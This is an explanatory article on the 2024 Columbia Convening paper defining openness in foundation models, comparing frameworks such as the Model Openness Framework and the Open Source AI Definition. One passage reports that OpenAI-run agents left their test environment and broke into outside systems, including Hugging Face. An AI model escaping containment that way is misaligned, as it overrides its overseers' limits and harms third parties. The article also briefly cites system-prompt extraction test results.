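# "Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models": the Columbia Convening's 2024 paper on what "open" means in AI

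## The question the paper answers and the meeting it came from

*Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024), by Basdevant, François and colleagues, examines what "open" means when applied to artificial intelligence. Its sixteen authors, from Mozilla, Columbia University, Meta, the Open Source Initiative and other organizations, wrote it after the Columbia Convening on Openness and AI, a one-day meeting in February 2024. The paper names the parts of an AI system that a developer can release or withhold, and describes what outsiders gain from having each one. The authors call this a "descriptive framework" and say they deliberately left out a definitive list of requirements for calling a system open, so that others could build definitions on top of the framework.

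A foundation model is a large AI model, such as the ones behind chatbots, that its developer trains on broad data and that other people can adapt to many tasks. European Union law uses the term "general-purpose AI model". Training sets the model's weights, which are numbers, often billions of them. The weights and some code are enough to run the model. Fine-tuning means training a finished model a little further on a smaller, more specific set of examples. If a developer publishes the weights, anyone with suitable hardware can run and fine-tune the model on their own machines. A developer can also keep the weights private and offer access through an API (application programming interface), which lets other people's programs send requests to the developer's servers and get answers back. A licence is the legal text that sets out what recipients may do with what they receive.

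### Why the software definition does not carry over

For software, the meaning of "open source" is fairly settled. It goes back to four freedoms that Richard Stallman, the founder of the free software movement, claimed for users: to use a program for any purpose, study how it works, modify it and share it. Studying and modifying a program depend on its source code, the text a programmer writes. A compiler translates that text into a binary, a file that machines can run but people can hardly read. Someone with the source code and a suitable licence can change a line, recompile the code and get a program that behaves differently. The code, compiler and licence are separate. Basdevant and colleagues point out that a programmer can write proprietary code with an open source compiler, or open source code with proprietary tools.

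No single file in a model plays the role that source code plays in software. According to the paper, some developers regard training as the equivalent of compilation, since data and training code go in and weights come out. That makes the training data (or the data and the code together) the source, and the weights a kind of binary. This view has some merit, because a person can learn almost nothing about how a model will behave by reading its weights. On this view, a company that publishes only the weights has done roughly what a software firm does when it gives a program away for free but keeps the source code private.

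People who want to change a model usually fine-tune its weights and rarely go back to the original training data, which fine-tuning doesn't require. In the open source tradition, the source is the form in which a programmer would prefer to make changes, so there is a good case for treating the weights as the source.

Both answers have problems. Recompiling a program usually costs very little, but retraining a large model takes hardware that few organisations can afford, so publishing the data would not let most people rebuild the model. Publishing the weights lets people modify a model but not study it properly, because someone who fine-tunes it cannot easily find out which texts it was trained on, or whether they included the questions in a benchmark. In software, people could use the same file to study and modify a program, whereas in AI the data is more useful for studying a model and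 the weights are more useful for modifying it.

Basdevant and colleagues consider a developer who trains a model on outside data. If some of the data later proves fraudulent, or a person withdraws consent to its use, deleting the record from the dataset does not change a model already trained on it, and they see no trivial way to remove the information short of retraining the whole system. Publishing weights is therefore not necessarily the privacy-preserving alternative to publishing data, since a model can retain some of its training data. Marda (2024), in *Technical Readout*, an earlier document from the same meeting, described removal more mildly as "often challenging and an ongoing research area". That wording seems safer, because researchers do have techniques for making a model "unlearn" particular material, though it is harder to show that the material is gone.

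One response is to replace the old phrase, as Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2026) do in their law review article, *Untangling AI Openness*. They coin "open spectrum AI" for systems that are free and publicly available to some degree. Basdevant and colleagues keep the word "open" but ask, each time, which part of the system it describes.

### The dispute of 2023

This became more than a matter for licensing specialists when governments began writing rules for foundation models. The EU was finishing its AI Act. In the United States, President Biden's executive order of October 2023 introduced reporting requirements for the largest models. Stanford HAI's *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) recounts that the order also gave the National Telecommunications and Information Administration a task in this area. In February 2024 the agency requested public comment on models with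 "widely available model weights". Lawmakers had to decide whether to encourage or restrict the release of weights, and researchers had spent the previous autumn disagreeing about it.

In September 2023 Elizabeth Seger and colleagues published *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* for the Centre for the Governance of AI, arguing that some highly capable models may be too risky to release. As Basdevant and colleagues summarise the worry, once a model's weights are public, malicious users can disable its safeguards and fine-tune new dangerous abilities into it. People who share this worry tend to favour "structured access", in which the developer keeps the weights, serves the model through an API and restricts what users can do with it. Some would allow a full release after a period of observation and an audit.

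Rishi Bommasani, Sayash Kapoor and colleagues replied to this line of thought in a December 2023 brief for Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI. They asked policymakers to judge open models by their marginal risk, meaning the risk that a release adds beyond what closed models and existing technology already make possible. If a downloadable model can write a convincing scam email, for instance, policymakers would ask how much it helps a scammer who already has a closed chatbot and a search engine. They also suggested that policymakers would often do better to intervene closer to where the harm happens.

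Much of the disagreement is about who bears the burden of proof. The cautious side wants evidence of safety before a release, because nobody can recall weights that thousands of people have downloaded, while the marginal-risk side wants evidence that the release adds danger before anyone restricts it. Neither side can settle much in general terms, because the answer depends on exactly what the developer is releasing and what surrounds it. A shared vocabulary would at least help them describe those things.

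On the eve of the UK AI Safety Summit in October 2023, Camille François of Columbia drafted a joint statement with Mark Surman and Ayah Bdeir of Mozilla. According to *Openness as Antidote*, an account from Columbia's Institute of Global Politics (IGP), its message was that openness is the antidote, not the poison, for safety and security. More than 1,800 people signed it. Mozilla conceded in *Introducing the Columbia Convening on Openness and AI* (2024) that the signatories held differing views of open source AI, but said they shared the belief that open, responsible and transparent approaches are critical to safety.

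All three drafters later co-wrote the framework, which readers should keep in mind when they see the word "descriptive". The framework prescribes nothing, but the paper's first sentence says that openness "must continue to be defended as a global priority". Its account of the opposing case is also rather rough. The paper cites Seger and colleagues for the view that openness is a primary driver of threats such as disinformation and non-consensual intimate imagery, but the title of their work limits it to "highly capable" models and includes "alternative methods" of pursuing the goals of open source. Mozilla was more even-handed when it released the framework. Its *Releasing a new paper on openness and artificial intelligence* criticizes some policymakers for blaming open access for risks without rigorous evidence, and enthusiasts for praising its benefits without saying how anyone would obtain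 them.

The dispute eased fairly quickly, at least among researchers. In July 2024, the Carnegie Endowment paper *Beyond Open vs. Closed* (Bateman, Baer and colleagues, 2024) described the conflict between "pro-open" and "anti-open" camps as receding. Its co-authors included Seger, as well as Deborah Raji and Glenn Brown, who had both attended the Columbia meeting.

### The meeting of 29 February 2024 and its documents

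Mozilla and the Columbia Institute of Global Politics hosted the convening. A subgroup wrote a background document beforehand to give participants some common ground, and the participants then spent a day working on a framework in person. Mozilla lists 44 participants. They came from companies that build or distribute open models and tools (Meta, IBM, Hugging Face, GitHub), non-profit laboratories (EleutherAI, the Allen Institute for AI), universities, and civil society groups such as the AI Now Institute, the Center for Democracy and Technology and the Partnership on AI. Investors and foundation staff also attended. Kapoor took part, as did Kevin Klyman, who co-wrote the Stanford brief on marginal risk with him.

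By Mozilla's account, the participants had "very divergent views". Some wanted developers to release models in stages, others cared more about parts of the system besides the model, and others wanted every part to be as open as possible. Some valued openness for its own sake and some as a means to competition, privacy or civil rights. But the guest list limited the range of views. Eleven of the 44 participants held a post or a fellowship at Mozilla or one of its ventures. Nobody on the list worked for OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, and neither Seger nor anyone else from the Centre for the Governance of AI appears on it. The participants broadly favoured openness and disagreed about its form, which suited a meeting meant to agree on terms but makes the results weaker evidence of any consensus on risk.

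Two short documents came before the paper, both dated 27 March 2024, although Mozilla announced them only in May. Marda's *Technical Readout* is for people who build AI systems. Tiwari's (2024) *Policy Readout* is for policymakers and, unlike the framework paper, makes recommendations to them. In *Readouts from the Columbia Convening on openness and AI*, Mozilla promised a longer document within weeks. The paper appeared as a preprint on 17 May, and Mozilla released it on 21 May, in the week of the AI Seoul Summit. Two years later, François and co-authors published a revised version, *Unpacking Open Source Artificial Intelligence*, in *Communications of the ACM*, a journal for computing professionals.

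| Document | Date | Author | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Technical Readout* | 27 March 2024 | Marda | Summarises the technical discussion for developers and lists open questions |
| *Policy Readout* | 27 March 2024 | Tiwari | Sets out benefits, drawbacks and recommendations for policymakers |
| *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* | 17 May 2024 (preprint); 21 May 2024 (Mozilla) | Basdevant and colleagues | Surveys earlier approaches and proposes the descriptive framework |
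| *Unpacking Open Source Artificial Intelligence* | 2026 | François and co-authors | Revises the framework paper for a journal readership |

The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the definition of open source for software and was then drafting one for AI, welcomed the meeting and described the effort as aligned with its own.

### The authors, and the version of 2026

All sixteen authors had attended the convening, and eleven of them worked for organisations that build open AI or argue for it. Six of the eleven had ties to Mozilla: Ayah Bdeir, Mark Surman, Nik Marda, Adrien Basdevant (who also practises at the law firm Entropy Law), Victor Storchan (of the company Mozilla.ai) and Justine Tunney (the founder of Mozilla's llamafile project). Yann LeCun was at Meta, Nathan Lambert at the Allen Institute for AI and Merouane Debbah at the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi, all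 of which have released models with downloadable weights. Brian Behlendorf came from the Linux Foundation and Stefano Maffulli from the Open Source Initiative. The other five authors were François at Columbia, Kapoor at Princeton, Kevin Bankston at the Center for Democracy and Technology, Govind Shivkumar at the Omidyar Network, a funder, and Helen King-Turvey at the consultancy Philanthropy Matters.

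Even so, the group was divided. In July 2023 the Open Source Initiative had publicly objected that the licence for Meta's Llama 2 was not open source, and its executive director and Meta's chief AI scientist both co-authored the paper. Deciding which models deserve the label would have meant settling that argument, which may be part of the reason the paper describes openness instead.

The journal version was out by August 2026, when an Open Source Initiative newsletter, *Why Openness Matters More Than Ever* (O'Brien, 2026), listed it among new research. Readers had new reasons to be interested in it. In July, agents run by OpenAI had left their test environment and broken into outside systems, including those of Hugging Face, the main platform for sharing open models. Columbia IGP reports that Hugging Face used a Chinese open-weight model to help contain the intrusion after closed American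 models had not helped. By then the US government was considering restrictions on open weights, and dozens of technology companies signed a letter against acting too soon.

François has replaced Basdevant as first author. The new title puts "open source" at the front, a slightly odd choice for a framework that declines to rule on that label and whose earlier title avoided it. The introduction makes the same argument with a different emphasis. In 2024 Basdevant and co-authors called defining openness vital for shared norms and good practice. In 2026 François and co-authors call "shared nomenclature" essential, meaning common terms for researchers, developers, policymakers and civil society. They use "AI systems" as shorthand for systems built with foundation models, and they acknowledge criticism of the term "AI" itself. They still decline, "intentionally", to give a definitive list of requirements.

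In Mozilla's *A New Framework for Open Source AI*, Surman says the revised framework treats openness as a gradient rather than a yes-or-no matter. The 2024 paper had presented gradients, scores and yes-or-no tests side by side. Surman and Columbia IGP also both mention governance, meaning the arrangements for overseeing a system once it is in use. The 2024 framework had no such category and grouped the attributes of a system's parts under documentation, safeguards and licensing, so governance may be new or may only be a looser way of summarizing those three headings.

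## The framework: components, attributes, and the difference between a model and a system

Basdevant and colleagues start their framework with what a developer produces while making a model. They then add the equipment that supports the model and the product built on it, and finally the documentation, safeguards and licences that apply to the whole. They limit the framework to systems whose weights outsiders can at least download, so it mostly excludes models offered only through an API.

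### The model stack

The model stack consists of datasets, code and weights, and its smaller parts roughly follow the steps of making a chatbot. A developer trains a model on a pre-training dataset, often a huge snapshot of the web, to get base weights. During training, the developer can save copies of the weights (intermediate checkpoints) at regular intervals. The base model only continues text, so the developer fine-tunes it on a smaller dataset of example tasks or dialogues, and often also on a preference dataset, in which people or other models have compared possible answers. This produces adapted weights, which the developer may compress to run the model on cheaper hardware. The developer tests the result on evaluation datasets. The code includes programs for preparing data, training, fine-tuning, evaluation and inference (running the finished model), as well as supporting libraries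 and the model's architecture (the design of its layers). Not every model has all of these parts, and the authors expect the list to change for models with other kinds of input and output.

The paper's first appendix describes what people gain from access to each part. Researchers can check pre-training data for bias and toxic text, and they have already documented hate speech in Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers train on. Base weights let people adapt a model to their own language and examine its internal workings. Intermediate checkpoints help researchers study how a model changes during training, which they can't learn from the final weights alone. If a developer publishes a reward model, which ranks another model's answers by how much people would like them, other teams can use it without collecting their own preference data. The appendix also covers evaluation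 prompts, the exact wording testers use to put benchmark questions to a model. Spacing, punctuation and capital letters can change a score considerably, so two companies' results may not be comparable unless both publish their prompts.

Some benefits of openness require access to several components at once. For example, someone with the datasets, the architecture and the data quality checks can help work out how a developer should divide a fixed computing budget between a bigger model and more training data.

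Nearly every entry in the appendix describes a benefit that "more openness can enable". In an earlier version of the list, Marda warned that its focus on benefits did not mean openness carried no risks. The appendix leaves out this warning, which is a pity because many people will read the appendix on its own.

### From model to system

The system stack has a product layer above the model and infrastructure below it. The product layer includes the user interface or API, output settings, system prompts (standing instructions that a developer adds to users' messages), guidelines for how users and the model interact, and telemetry (the record of how people use the product). The infrastructure includes chips, storage and communications equipment, drivers, compilers and machine learning frameworks. Basdevant and colleagues take the distinction between a model and a system from the EU AI Act, which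 treats a model as an essential component of an AI system. A model becomes a system only when someone adds further components, such as a user interface.

A model and the system around it can differ greatly in openness. A company can download open weights, add a secret system prompt and an undisclosed content filter, and sell a chatbot that nobody outside the company can inspect. OpenAI made a similar distinction when it released the weights of its gpt-oss models in August 2025. It explains in the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) that it chose the name "model card" over "system card" because other people will build the models into many different systems.

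The infrastructure layer was a late addition. In March 2024 Marda listed hardware and firmware among the things participants had discussed adding, and by May the authors had put both in the stack. They did not include other suggestions from the same list, such as the make-up of the developer's organisation.

The paper covers these outer layers in less detail than the model stack. Its appendix has no entry for chips or telemetry, so it names these parts without explaining what anyone would gain if a company opened them. It does explain why infrastructure matters. Adapting a large model to a specialised field can require heavy spending on GPUs, the chips that do most AI computing, so open weights do not necessarily reduce the dominance of well-funded laboratories.

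### Licences, documents and safeguards as attributes

"Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models" argues that some earlier frameworks mixed up the parts of a system with the things attached to those parts. It calls the attached things attributes and divides them into documentation, safeguards and licensing.

The reasoning is clearest for licences. A company can release the same weights file under a licence that allows any use or under one that forbids commercial use. One release can also carry several licences. The paper notes that open source licences written for code may not suit weights, which are closer to data. Dataset licensing is in a worse state, since research the paper cites found that over 70% of the licences for popular datasets on GitHub and Hugging Face were "Unspecified". If a developer says only that a release has "an open source licence", people still need to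 know which part it covers.

Safeguards are attributes for a different reason. A developer can add one at almost any stage, from filtering the training data to checking the finished answer, and the authors think a safeguard's effect depends on the system around it. Listing safeguards as a component, alongside the weights, would suggest that safety is a separate part to release with the model.

Documentation fits the distinction between components and attributes less well. A data sheet is like an attribute in that it describes a dataset, but a developer can also publish, withhold or license the sheet separately, like a component.

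The Open Source Initiative's *Exploring openness in AI* notes that the paper emphasises treating safeguards, licences and documents as attributes. Two months earlier, Marda's *Technical Readout* had sorted the same material into artifacts, documentation and distribution.

| Item | *Technical Readout*, March 2024 | Framework paper, May 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Datasets, code, weights | Artifacts | Components of the model stack |
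| Guardrails, such as content filters and system prompts | Artifacts | Safeguards |
| Data documentation, model cards, publications | Documentation | Documentation |
| Licences | Distribution | Licensing |
| Type of release, user policy | Distribution | Safeguards |
| Hardware, firmware | Suggested for future work | Infrastructure layer |

Moving the guardrails makes sense, but breaking up "distribution" left one item in an odd place. Gated access, where people must register or get approval before they download a model, can reasonably count as a safeguard. A hosted inference endpoint, a server on which the developer runs the model for customers, is now under the same heading, but it fit better under "distribution" because the paper discusses it in terms of convenience and performance.

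People also tend to lose the distinction when they summarise the framework. In 2026 Mozilla listed documentation among the "component parts" of the stack. *A Cartography of Open Collaboration in Open Source AI* (2025) reduces the framework to infrastructure, model components and product, and omits the attributes.

### Objects with two roles

System prompts appear in the product layer and, in the appendix, among the safeguards. The appendix defines them as text that gives a model content moderation rules, but they have other uses. For example, developers can write "Reasoning: low" in gpt-oss-120b's system prompt to make the model think for less time. They can also use the prompt to forbid the model to reveal a password. How reliably the model follows such a rule depends on its weights. In OpenAI's tests, gpt-oss-120b resisted attempts to extract its system prompt 83% of the time, compared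 with 99% for the company's closed model o4-mini.

Safety-tuned weights are harder to classify. The appendix lists them under weights, because they come from fine-tuning, and under guardrails, because the fine-tuning taught the model to refuse certain requests. A developer can delete a system prompt without changing the model, but refusal training changes the same weights that store everything else the model has learned, so releasing those weights also releases the safeguard.

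Safeguard models, which inspect the main model's inputs or outputs, add a further complication because they are separate models with their own datasets, weights and licences. An attribute of one model can therefore be a complete model stack.

The overlap between components and attributes does little harm to the framework as a description. The terms work better as names for roles than as mutually exclusive categories, and a careful writer can list a system prompt under both. But if someone counts entries, a company that releases safety-tuned weights could get credit for them twice. A note in the paper that the lists overlap could have prevented some confusion.

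### Two releases, part by part

OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and the Swiss model Apertus-70B both have weights that anyone can download. Researchers at EPFL, ETH Zurich and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre developed Apertus with public use in mind. The table below draws on their technical report, *Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025), the Swiss AI Initiative's model card, *Apertus 70B 2509*, and OpenAI's model card. It also draws on the European Open Source AI Index, which describes releases part by part and lists nothing under training code or data sheets for gpt-oss-120b. A token is a word or a piece of one.

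| Part | gpt-oss-120b | Apertus-70B |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training data | Not released; OpenAI mentions trillions of tokens of text, with a focus on science, coding and general knowledge | 15 trillion tokens in 1,811 languages from openly available sources, with scripts to rebuild the dataset |
| Fine-tuning and preference data | Described in outline | Code for assembling the data, and several datasets made by the team |
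| Training code | None listed | Released |
| Inference code | Tokenizer, chat format and reference tools | Support in the public Transformers and vLLM libraries |
| Evaluation | Results and descriptions of the tests | Results and evaluation code |
| Architecture | Described: 36 layers, 116.8 billion parameters, of which 5.1 billion are active for each token | Described: 80 layers, 70 billion parameters, all active |
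| Base weights | None listed | Released |
| Intermediate checkpoints | None listed | Released |
| Weights tuned for chat | Released | Released |
| Compressed weights | Released, at 4.25 bits for most parameters | None listed; weights are at 16 bits |
| Product layer | Chat format and tools for developers to build on | Chatbot system prompt printed in the report |
| Infrastructure | Trained on NVIDIA H100 chips for 2.1 million chip-hours | Trained on up to 4,096 NVIDIA GH200 chips |
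| Documentation | Detailed model card | Technical report, model card and data sheets |
| Licence | Apache 2.0 and a usage policy | Permissive licences |
| Safeguards | Filtering of hazardous biological material; training to refuse; further safeguards left to deployers | Filtering of toxic and personal data; training that limits word-for-word recall; no output filter for personal data yet |

The phrase "open weights" fits both gpt-oss-120b and Apertus-70B, but leaves out most of the difference between them. Someone with gpt-oss-120b can run it offline, fine-tune it and build a business on it, but cannot check whether a benchmark's questions were in the training data. Apertus-70B's users can check this and follow the model through its intermediate checkpoints, and in principle they could repeat the training if they had a few thousand GPUs.

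Several cells need more than a yes or no. The Swiss team provides scripts for reconstructing the training data, so outsiders have to rebuild it before they can search all of it. OpenAI provides a paragraph about its data, which gives some information but doesn't let anyone look for a particular text.

The licence row shows why it helps to attach licences to individual parts. SemiAnalysis' *gptoss 120b* cites OpenAI's statement that the weights, inference implementations, tool environments and tokenizers are all under Apache 2.0, while the European Open Source AI Index lists that licence for the weights only. OpenAI's statement is the better guide to what OpenAI licensed, but readers could not have spotted the disagreement if both sources had written only "Apache 2.0". The usage policy is a separate file. On the Hugging Face page, OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b*, it is 201 bytes, or about two sentences,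 compared with 11.4 kilobytes for the licence.

Attributes can also change from one version of a model to the next. According to Hack Apertus, the page for a series of programming contests based on the model, the weights of the newer Apertus 1.5 are gated, so entrants must log in and accept conditions before downloading them. Rietz-Pankoke, Russo and Anchisi, in *Apertus 1.5*, still describe the model as "fully open". The framework can record this restriction under the type of release, while a list of released parts would omit it.

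### Fifteen goals and no map

The paper gives fifteen examples of what people hope to achieve through openness and stresses that the list is incomplete. Four concern research and learning: reproducible science, shared knowledge, studies of problems such as bias and environmental impact, and unexpected discoveries. Four concern development: a community of developers, reusable building blocks, models trained on more diverse sources, and training and inference that use fewer resources. Four concern scrutiny: audits, the discovery of bugs and security flaws, tools for regulators and independent researchers, and recourse for people harmed by a decision. The remaining three are economic: cheaper procurement, independence from any single supplier, and competition.

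The entry on recourse is the weakest. The paper says that in closed systems "there is no recourse" when a decision harms someone. That seems too strong, because customers can still complain to a bank that uses a closed model to refuse loans, and a court can order the bank to explain its decisions. Publishing the weights would help an expert witness in such a case but would not give the customer a right to appeal.

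The list is useful mainly because different goals need different parts. A hospital that wants to avoid dependence on a supplier needs weights, inference code and a licence that permits its use, and gpt-oss-120b provides roughly that. A researcher who wants to reproduce a training run also needs the data and training code. The paper does not identify which parts each of its fifteen goals needs. Its appendix names some benefits of each part, but readers can't simply infer from these the smallest set of parts that achieves a given goal, particularly when several parts are necessary together.

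Participants at the convening wanted a guide that would turn a developer's goals into advice on which parts to open and how. The *Technical Readout* left that for later work, and the paper also leaves open which subset of components matters for which use. Marda had already identified this gap, which is probably the framework's most important one for a developer deciding what to release.

### What people can do with the parts

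Some researchers think a list of parts is the wrong place to start. In *Opening the Scope of Openness in AI*, Paris, Moon and Guo (2025) looked for ideas of openness beyond open source software. They used topic modelling, a statistical method that finds groups of words that tend to occur together, then analysed 98 concepts of openness from different fields. They sorted these into a taxonomy with three themes, which *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026) lists as interactivity, freedom and inclusiveness. They argue that people who take their idea of openness from software also adopt assumptions about its advantages, and that those advantages do not fully carry over to AI.

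Paris and colleagues cite the Columbia framework in their introduction, for the idea that openness is a matter of degree and has several parts, but they do not examine it. They separate three ways of describing openness: by the properties of a system and its release, by the actions it allows, and by the effects people want from it. This distinction can still be used to object to the Columbia framework.

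Paris and Rismani (2025) develop that objection in *When Openness Fails*. A licence may allow anyone to modify a model's weights, but most people still cannot do so if fine-tuning takes more computing power than they can afford. They also imagine an organisation that builds a language model for a minority dialect and releases the weights, code, training data and documentation on generous terms. The speakers may not know that "open source" means they can download and change the model. Their institutions may adapt it once and then lack the staff to maintain it. If another organisation owns the training data, it may keep later versions closed. The release would do well on any checklist of components, but the community could still depend on the people who built the model.

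"Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models" acknowledges part of this problem. It includes infrastructure in the stack and discusses the cost of GPUs, and Marda noted that expense and legal risk may limit openness more than developers' choices do. Even so, the framework's components and attributes are nearly all properties of a release. The paper uses the phrase "can enable" to introduce actions and effects, but says little about the conditions under which a benefit would follow. The same omission explains why it doesn't map goals to parts, since such a map requires assumptions about who receives the parts and what they can afford.

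On the other hand, a developer cannot describe the circumstances of everyone who might download a model, and those circumstances change for reasons outside the developer's control, such as the chip prices and export controls that Paris and Rismani mention. A single inventory is still useful because each reader can compare it with their own budget and skills. Someone with one 80-gigabyte GPU can run gpt-oss-120b as OpenAI supplies it. The weights of Apertus-70B take up about 140 gigabytes at 16 bits each, so the same person would have to compress them or use the smaller 8-billion-parameter version, even though the Swiss team released far more of its work than OpenAI did.

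## Gradient, score or yes-or-no: how openness is judged

A list of a model's parts is useful for studying that model closely, but someone choosing among fifty models, or writing a rule for all of them, usually wants a shorter answer. Basdevant and colleagues sort earlier methods of judging openness into three families. Gradients place each release on a scale from closed to open, criteria scores add up marks for a list of features, and binary tests give a yes or a no.

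### Three families

The Columbia Convening paper's main example of a gradient is Irene Solaiman's 2023 paper, *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*. Solaiman describes six levels of access: fully closed, gradual or staged, hosted, cloud-based or API, downloadable, and fully open. Developers near the closed end can limit misuse more easily, but they concentrate power in their own hands.

The ordering works well as long as access to every part of a model increases together. But if a developer published all its training data and code and kept the weights behind an API, the model would rank a level below many downloadable ones that researchers could study less well. Other gradients avoid this by using more than one scale. The Digital Public Goods Alliance and UNICEF grade data, model and code separately, and Stella Biderman of the non-profit laboratory EleutherAI drew triangular charts with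 a corner for each of code, data and weights. These keep more of the information but no longer rank models, because a triangle doesn't show whether data counts for more than weights.

In "Opening up ChatGPT", a 2023 project, Andreas Liesenfeld and colleagues at Radboud University score chat models by marking each feature as open, partly open or closed. The features cover availability (code, data, weights, licence), documentation, and how people get access, such as through a software package or an API. Basdevant and colleagues say there are 13 features but list 14. The project's successor, the European Open Source AI Index, also uses 14, according to OpenUK, a British open technology organisation.

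In their list, six features concern availability and six concern documentation. If every feature counts equally, a developer can make up for a secret dataset by writing a model card and getting a paper through peer review. That may suit a reader who wants to understand a model's limits, but it is little help to somebody who wants to retrain it. Equal weighting therefore favours some uses over others, and people who see only the total can't tell which ones.

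Scores also depend on who supplies the evidence. Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index rates developers on 100 indicators. OpenUK reports that the average rose from 37 in October 2023 to 58 in May 2024, when companies reported on themselves, and fell to 41 in December 2025 under closer supervision. DeepSeek, which has released model weights under a permissive licence, scored only 32 because the index measures disclosure, not access. EleutherAI objected that scoring can turn transparency into a goal in itself rather than a means to ends such as accountability.

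The Open Source Initiative says it is "championing a binary approach". This makes practical sense because people who build on open source software rely on anyone being free to use it for any purpose, and a company's lawyers can't rely on that freedom if the licence grants only part of it. Nobel and colleagues call dividing AI into open and closed a "dangerous oversimplification" because different parties control different components. This is a strong objection to having only two categories in a policy debate, though it is weaker against a test for who may use a particular label.

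The main drawback of a binary test is that it doesn't show how close a developer came to passing. A developer who releases everything except the training code gets the same verdict as one who releases nothing.

### Where the paper stands

Basdevant and colleagues say each part of a system can be "released more or less openly". This amounts to a separate gradient for each part, but they don't define levels for these gradients or a threshold at which a system becomes open.

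Marda had gone a little further in the *Technical Readout*, which included a draft diagram of possible levels of openness for each part. A "path" in the diagram connected choices that are useful only in combination. For example, reproducing research may require a certain level of access to the code, data and weights together.

Gradients and scores can both mislead when a benefit depends on several parts together. A developer who releases code and weights but no data has opened two of the three parts and might expect two thirds of the credit, but nobody can repeat the training run without the data. In such cases, a yes-or-no test for the required combination is more accurate than a total. This supports using several yes-or-no tests, each for a different purpose, which the paper allows.

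Basdevant and colleagues are less convincing when they sort earlier work into categories. Their "binary" category includes Pythia, a set of 16 models for which EleutherAI published 154 training checkpoints each, and OLMo, which the Allen Institute for AI released with its full datasets, training code and more than 500 checkpoints. Both are very open releases, but neither provides a test for judging other models. Pythia and OLMo would have fit better in a fourth category for exemplary releases.

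The same heading includes the Linux Foundation's Model Openness Framework (MOF), which looks more like a gradient because it has three classes. In *The Model Openness Framework*, White, Osborne and colleagues (2024) anticipate and reject this reading. They treat openness as a yes-or-no question about licences and use the classes to rank completeness, meaning how many of a model's parts the developer has released. This distinction justifies the Columbia paper's choice of heading, although White and colleagues blur it by writing that their process finds a model's "location on the spectrum". The MOF combines a binary test with a ranking, but OpenUK groups it with approaches that treat openness as a matter of degree.

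### The Model Openness Framework as a layer on top

A developer who wants a MOF class lists everything it produced, matches the items to the MOF's components and checks each licence. The model gets the highest class whose required components are all available under acceptable licences.

| Class | Required components |
|---|---|
| III. Open Model | Architecture, final weights, technical report, evaluation results, model card, data card |
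| II. Open Tooling | Everything in Class III, plus training, inference and evaluation code, and evaluation data |
| I. Open Science | Everything in Class II, plus a research paper, the training datasets, data-processing code and intermediate checkpoints |

In the third appendix of their paper, Basdevant and colleagues map White and colleagues' Model Openness Framework (MOF) onto their own framework and call it a "normative layer". Their framework lists a data card as something a developer can publish or withhold. The MOF requires the developer to publish it, with a suitable licence, to reach even the lowest class. The MOF covers only part of their framework, because White and colleagues exclude safety, red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) and the components used to serve a model to customers. A company could therefore earn the top class for a model while disclosing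 nothing about the product built on it.

The appendix gives two different counts, first 17 items and then 15 components plus a configuration file, which makes 16. White and colleagues are also inconsistent, giving 17 components in one place and 16 in another. Their licence table resolves the discrepancy. It lists 16 components, and the configuration file, which records what a release contains and under which licences, brings the total to 17.

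The MOF is stricter about licences than about data. White and colleagues would class GPT-J, an EleutherAI model under the Apache 2.0 licence, as open. They reject BLOOM, from the BigScience research collaboration, because its licence restricts how people may use it. Yet BLOOM is near the top of the European Open Source AI Index. The standards disagree mostly because the MOF treats a restrictive licence as disqualifying, while the index treats it as one mark among 14.

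The MOF accepts training data under any licence, or none, even in Class I. Developers rarely own the copyright in the text they train on, so they cannot license it to others. The concession is reasonable, but the "gold standard" release may therefore include data that people can inspect without having a clear right to reuse it.

Developers must leave any component with a custom or restrictive licence out of the MOF's configuration file, so someone who reads only the file cannot tell a component with a restrictive licence from one the developer never released. Developers also assess themselves, and the MOF relies on others to dispute false claims.

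### The Open Source AI Definition

The appendix describes a second standard, the Open Source Initiative's Open Source AI Definition (OSAID), which was then at draft 0.0.8. The draft applied Stallman's four freedoms (to use, study, modify and share) to AI systems and set licence requirements for 11 of the MOF's components.

Draft 0.0.9 followed on 22 August 2024, according to All Things Open, the conference where the Open Source Initiative planned to present the finished version. The initiative's board approved version 1.0 that October. The initiative brought together more than 100 people from 27 countries for the work, according to its *Report from OSS EU 2025 and AI_dev*.

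Version 1.0 requires the weights and the code used to prepare the data and train the model. For the training data, developers must release either the data or a detailed account of how they built it, as Katie Steen-James explains in the Open Source Initiative's *Open Weights Are Good. Open Source Is Better* (2026). OpenUK describes the standard as enough information to recreate the data.

Mozilla, which endorsed the definition, defended this flexibility, arguing that full datasets can be difficult to share and that a stricter rule would exclude much otherwise open work. It also acknowledged that some people would disagree with parts of the definition. Supporters of a stricter rule have a reasonable case. A well-funded team could use a detailed account of the data to assemble similar data and train a similar model, but nobody could search the original data for a particular person's name or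 a benchmark question.

In Steen-James's own example of what Open Source AI makes possible, researchers inserted new facts into the training data of the Allen Institute's Olmo and watched the model memorise and forget them. They used the full dataset and the checkpoints. The OSAID does not require the full dataset, so a model could meet the definition and still not support that experiment. The OSAID's data requirements fall somewhere between those of the MOF's Class II, which requires only a data card, and Class I.

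### Two models, several verdicts

The inventories of gpt-oss-120b and Apertus-70B in the previous section allow a direct comparison of the approaches. Some of the verdicts below are inferences from what OpenAI and the Swiss team released. The score uses only the six availability features from "Opening up ChatGPT" and counts a partial release as half a point.

| Approach | gpt-oss-120b | Apertus-70B |
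|---|---|---|
| Solaiman's gradient | Downloadable, the fifth of six levels | Fully open, the sixth level |
| Availability score (out of 6) | About 2.5: chat weights, licence and some code | About 5: half marks for pre-training data and for later training data |
| MOF | Probably below Class III | Probably Class I |
| OSAID | Fails: no training code and no detailed account of the data | Appears to pass |

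Of these approaches, the gradient separates the models least. It places them one level apart, the same distance as between gpt-oss-120b and a model that OpenAI offers only through an API. The OSAID instead groups gpt-oss-120b with the API-only model. A hospital that needs to keep patient records on its own computers would find the gradient more useful, while a researcher checking for leaked benchmark questions would prefer the OSAID.

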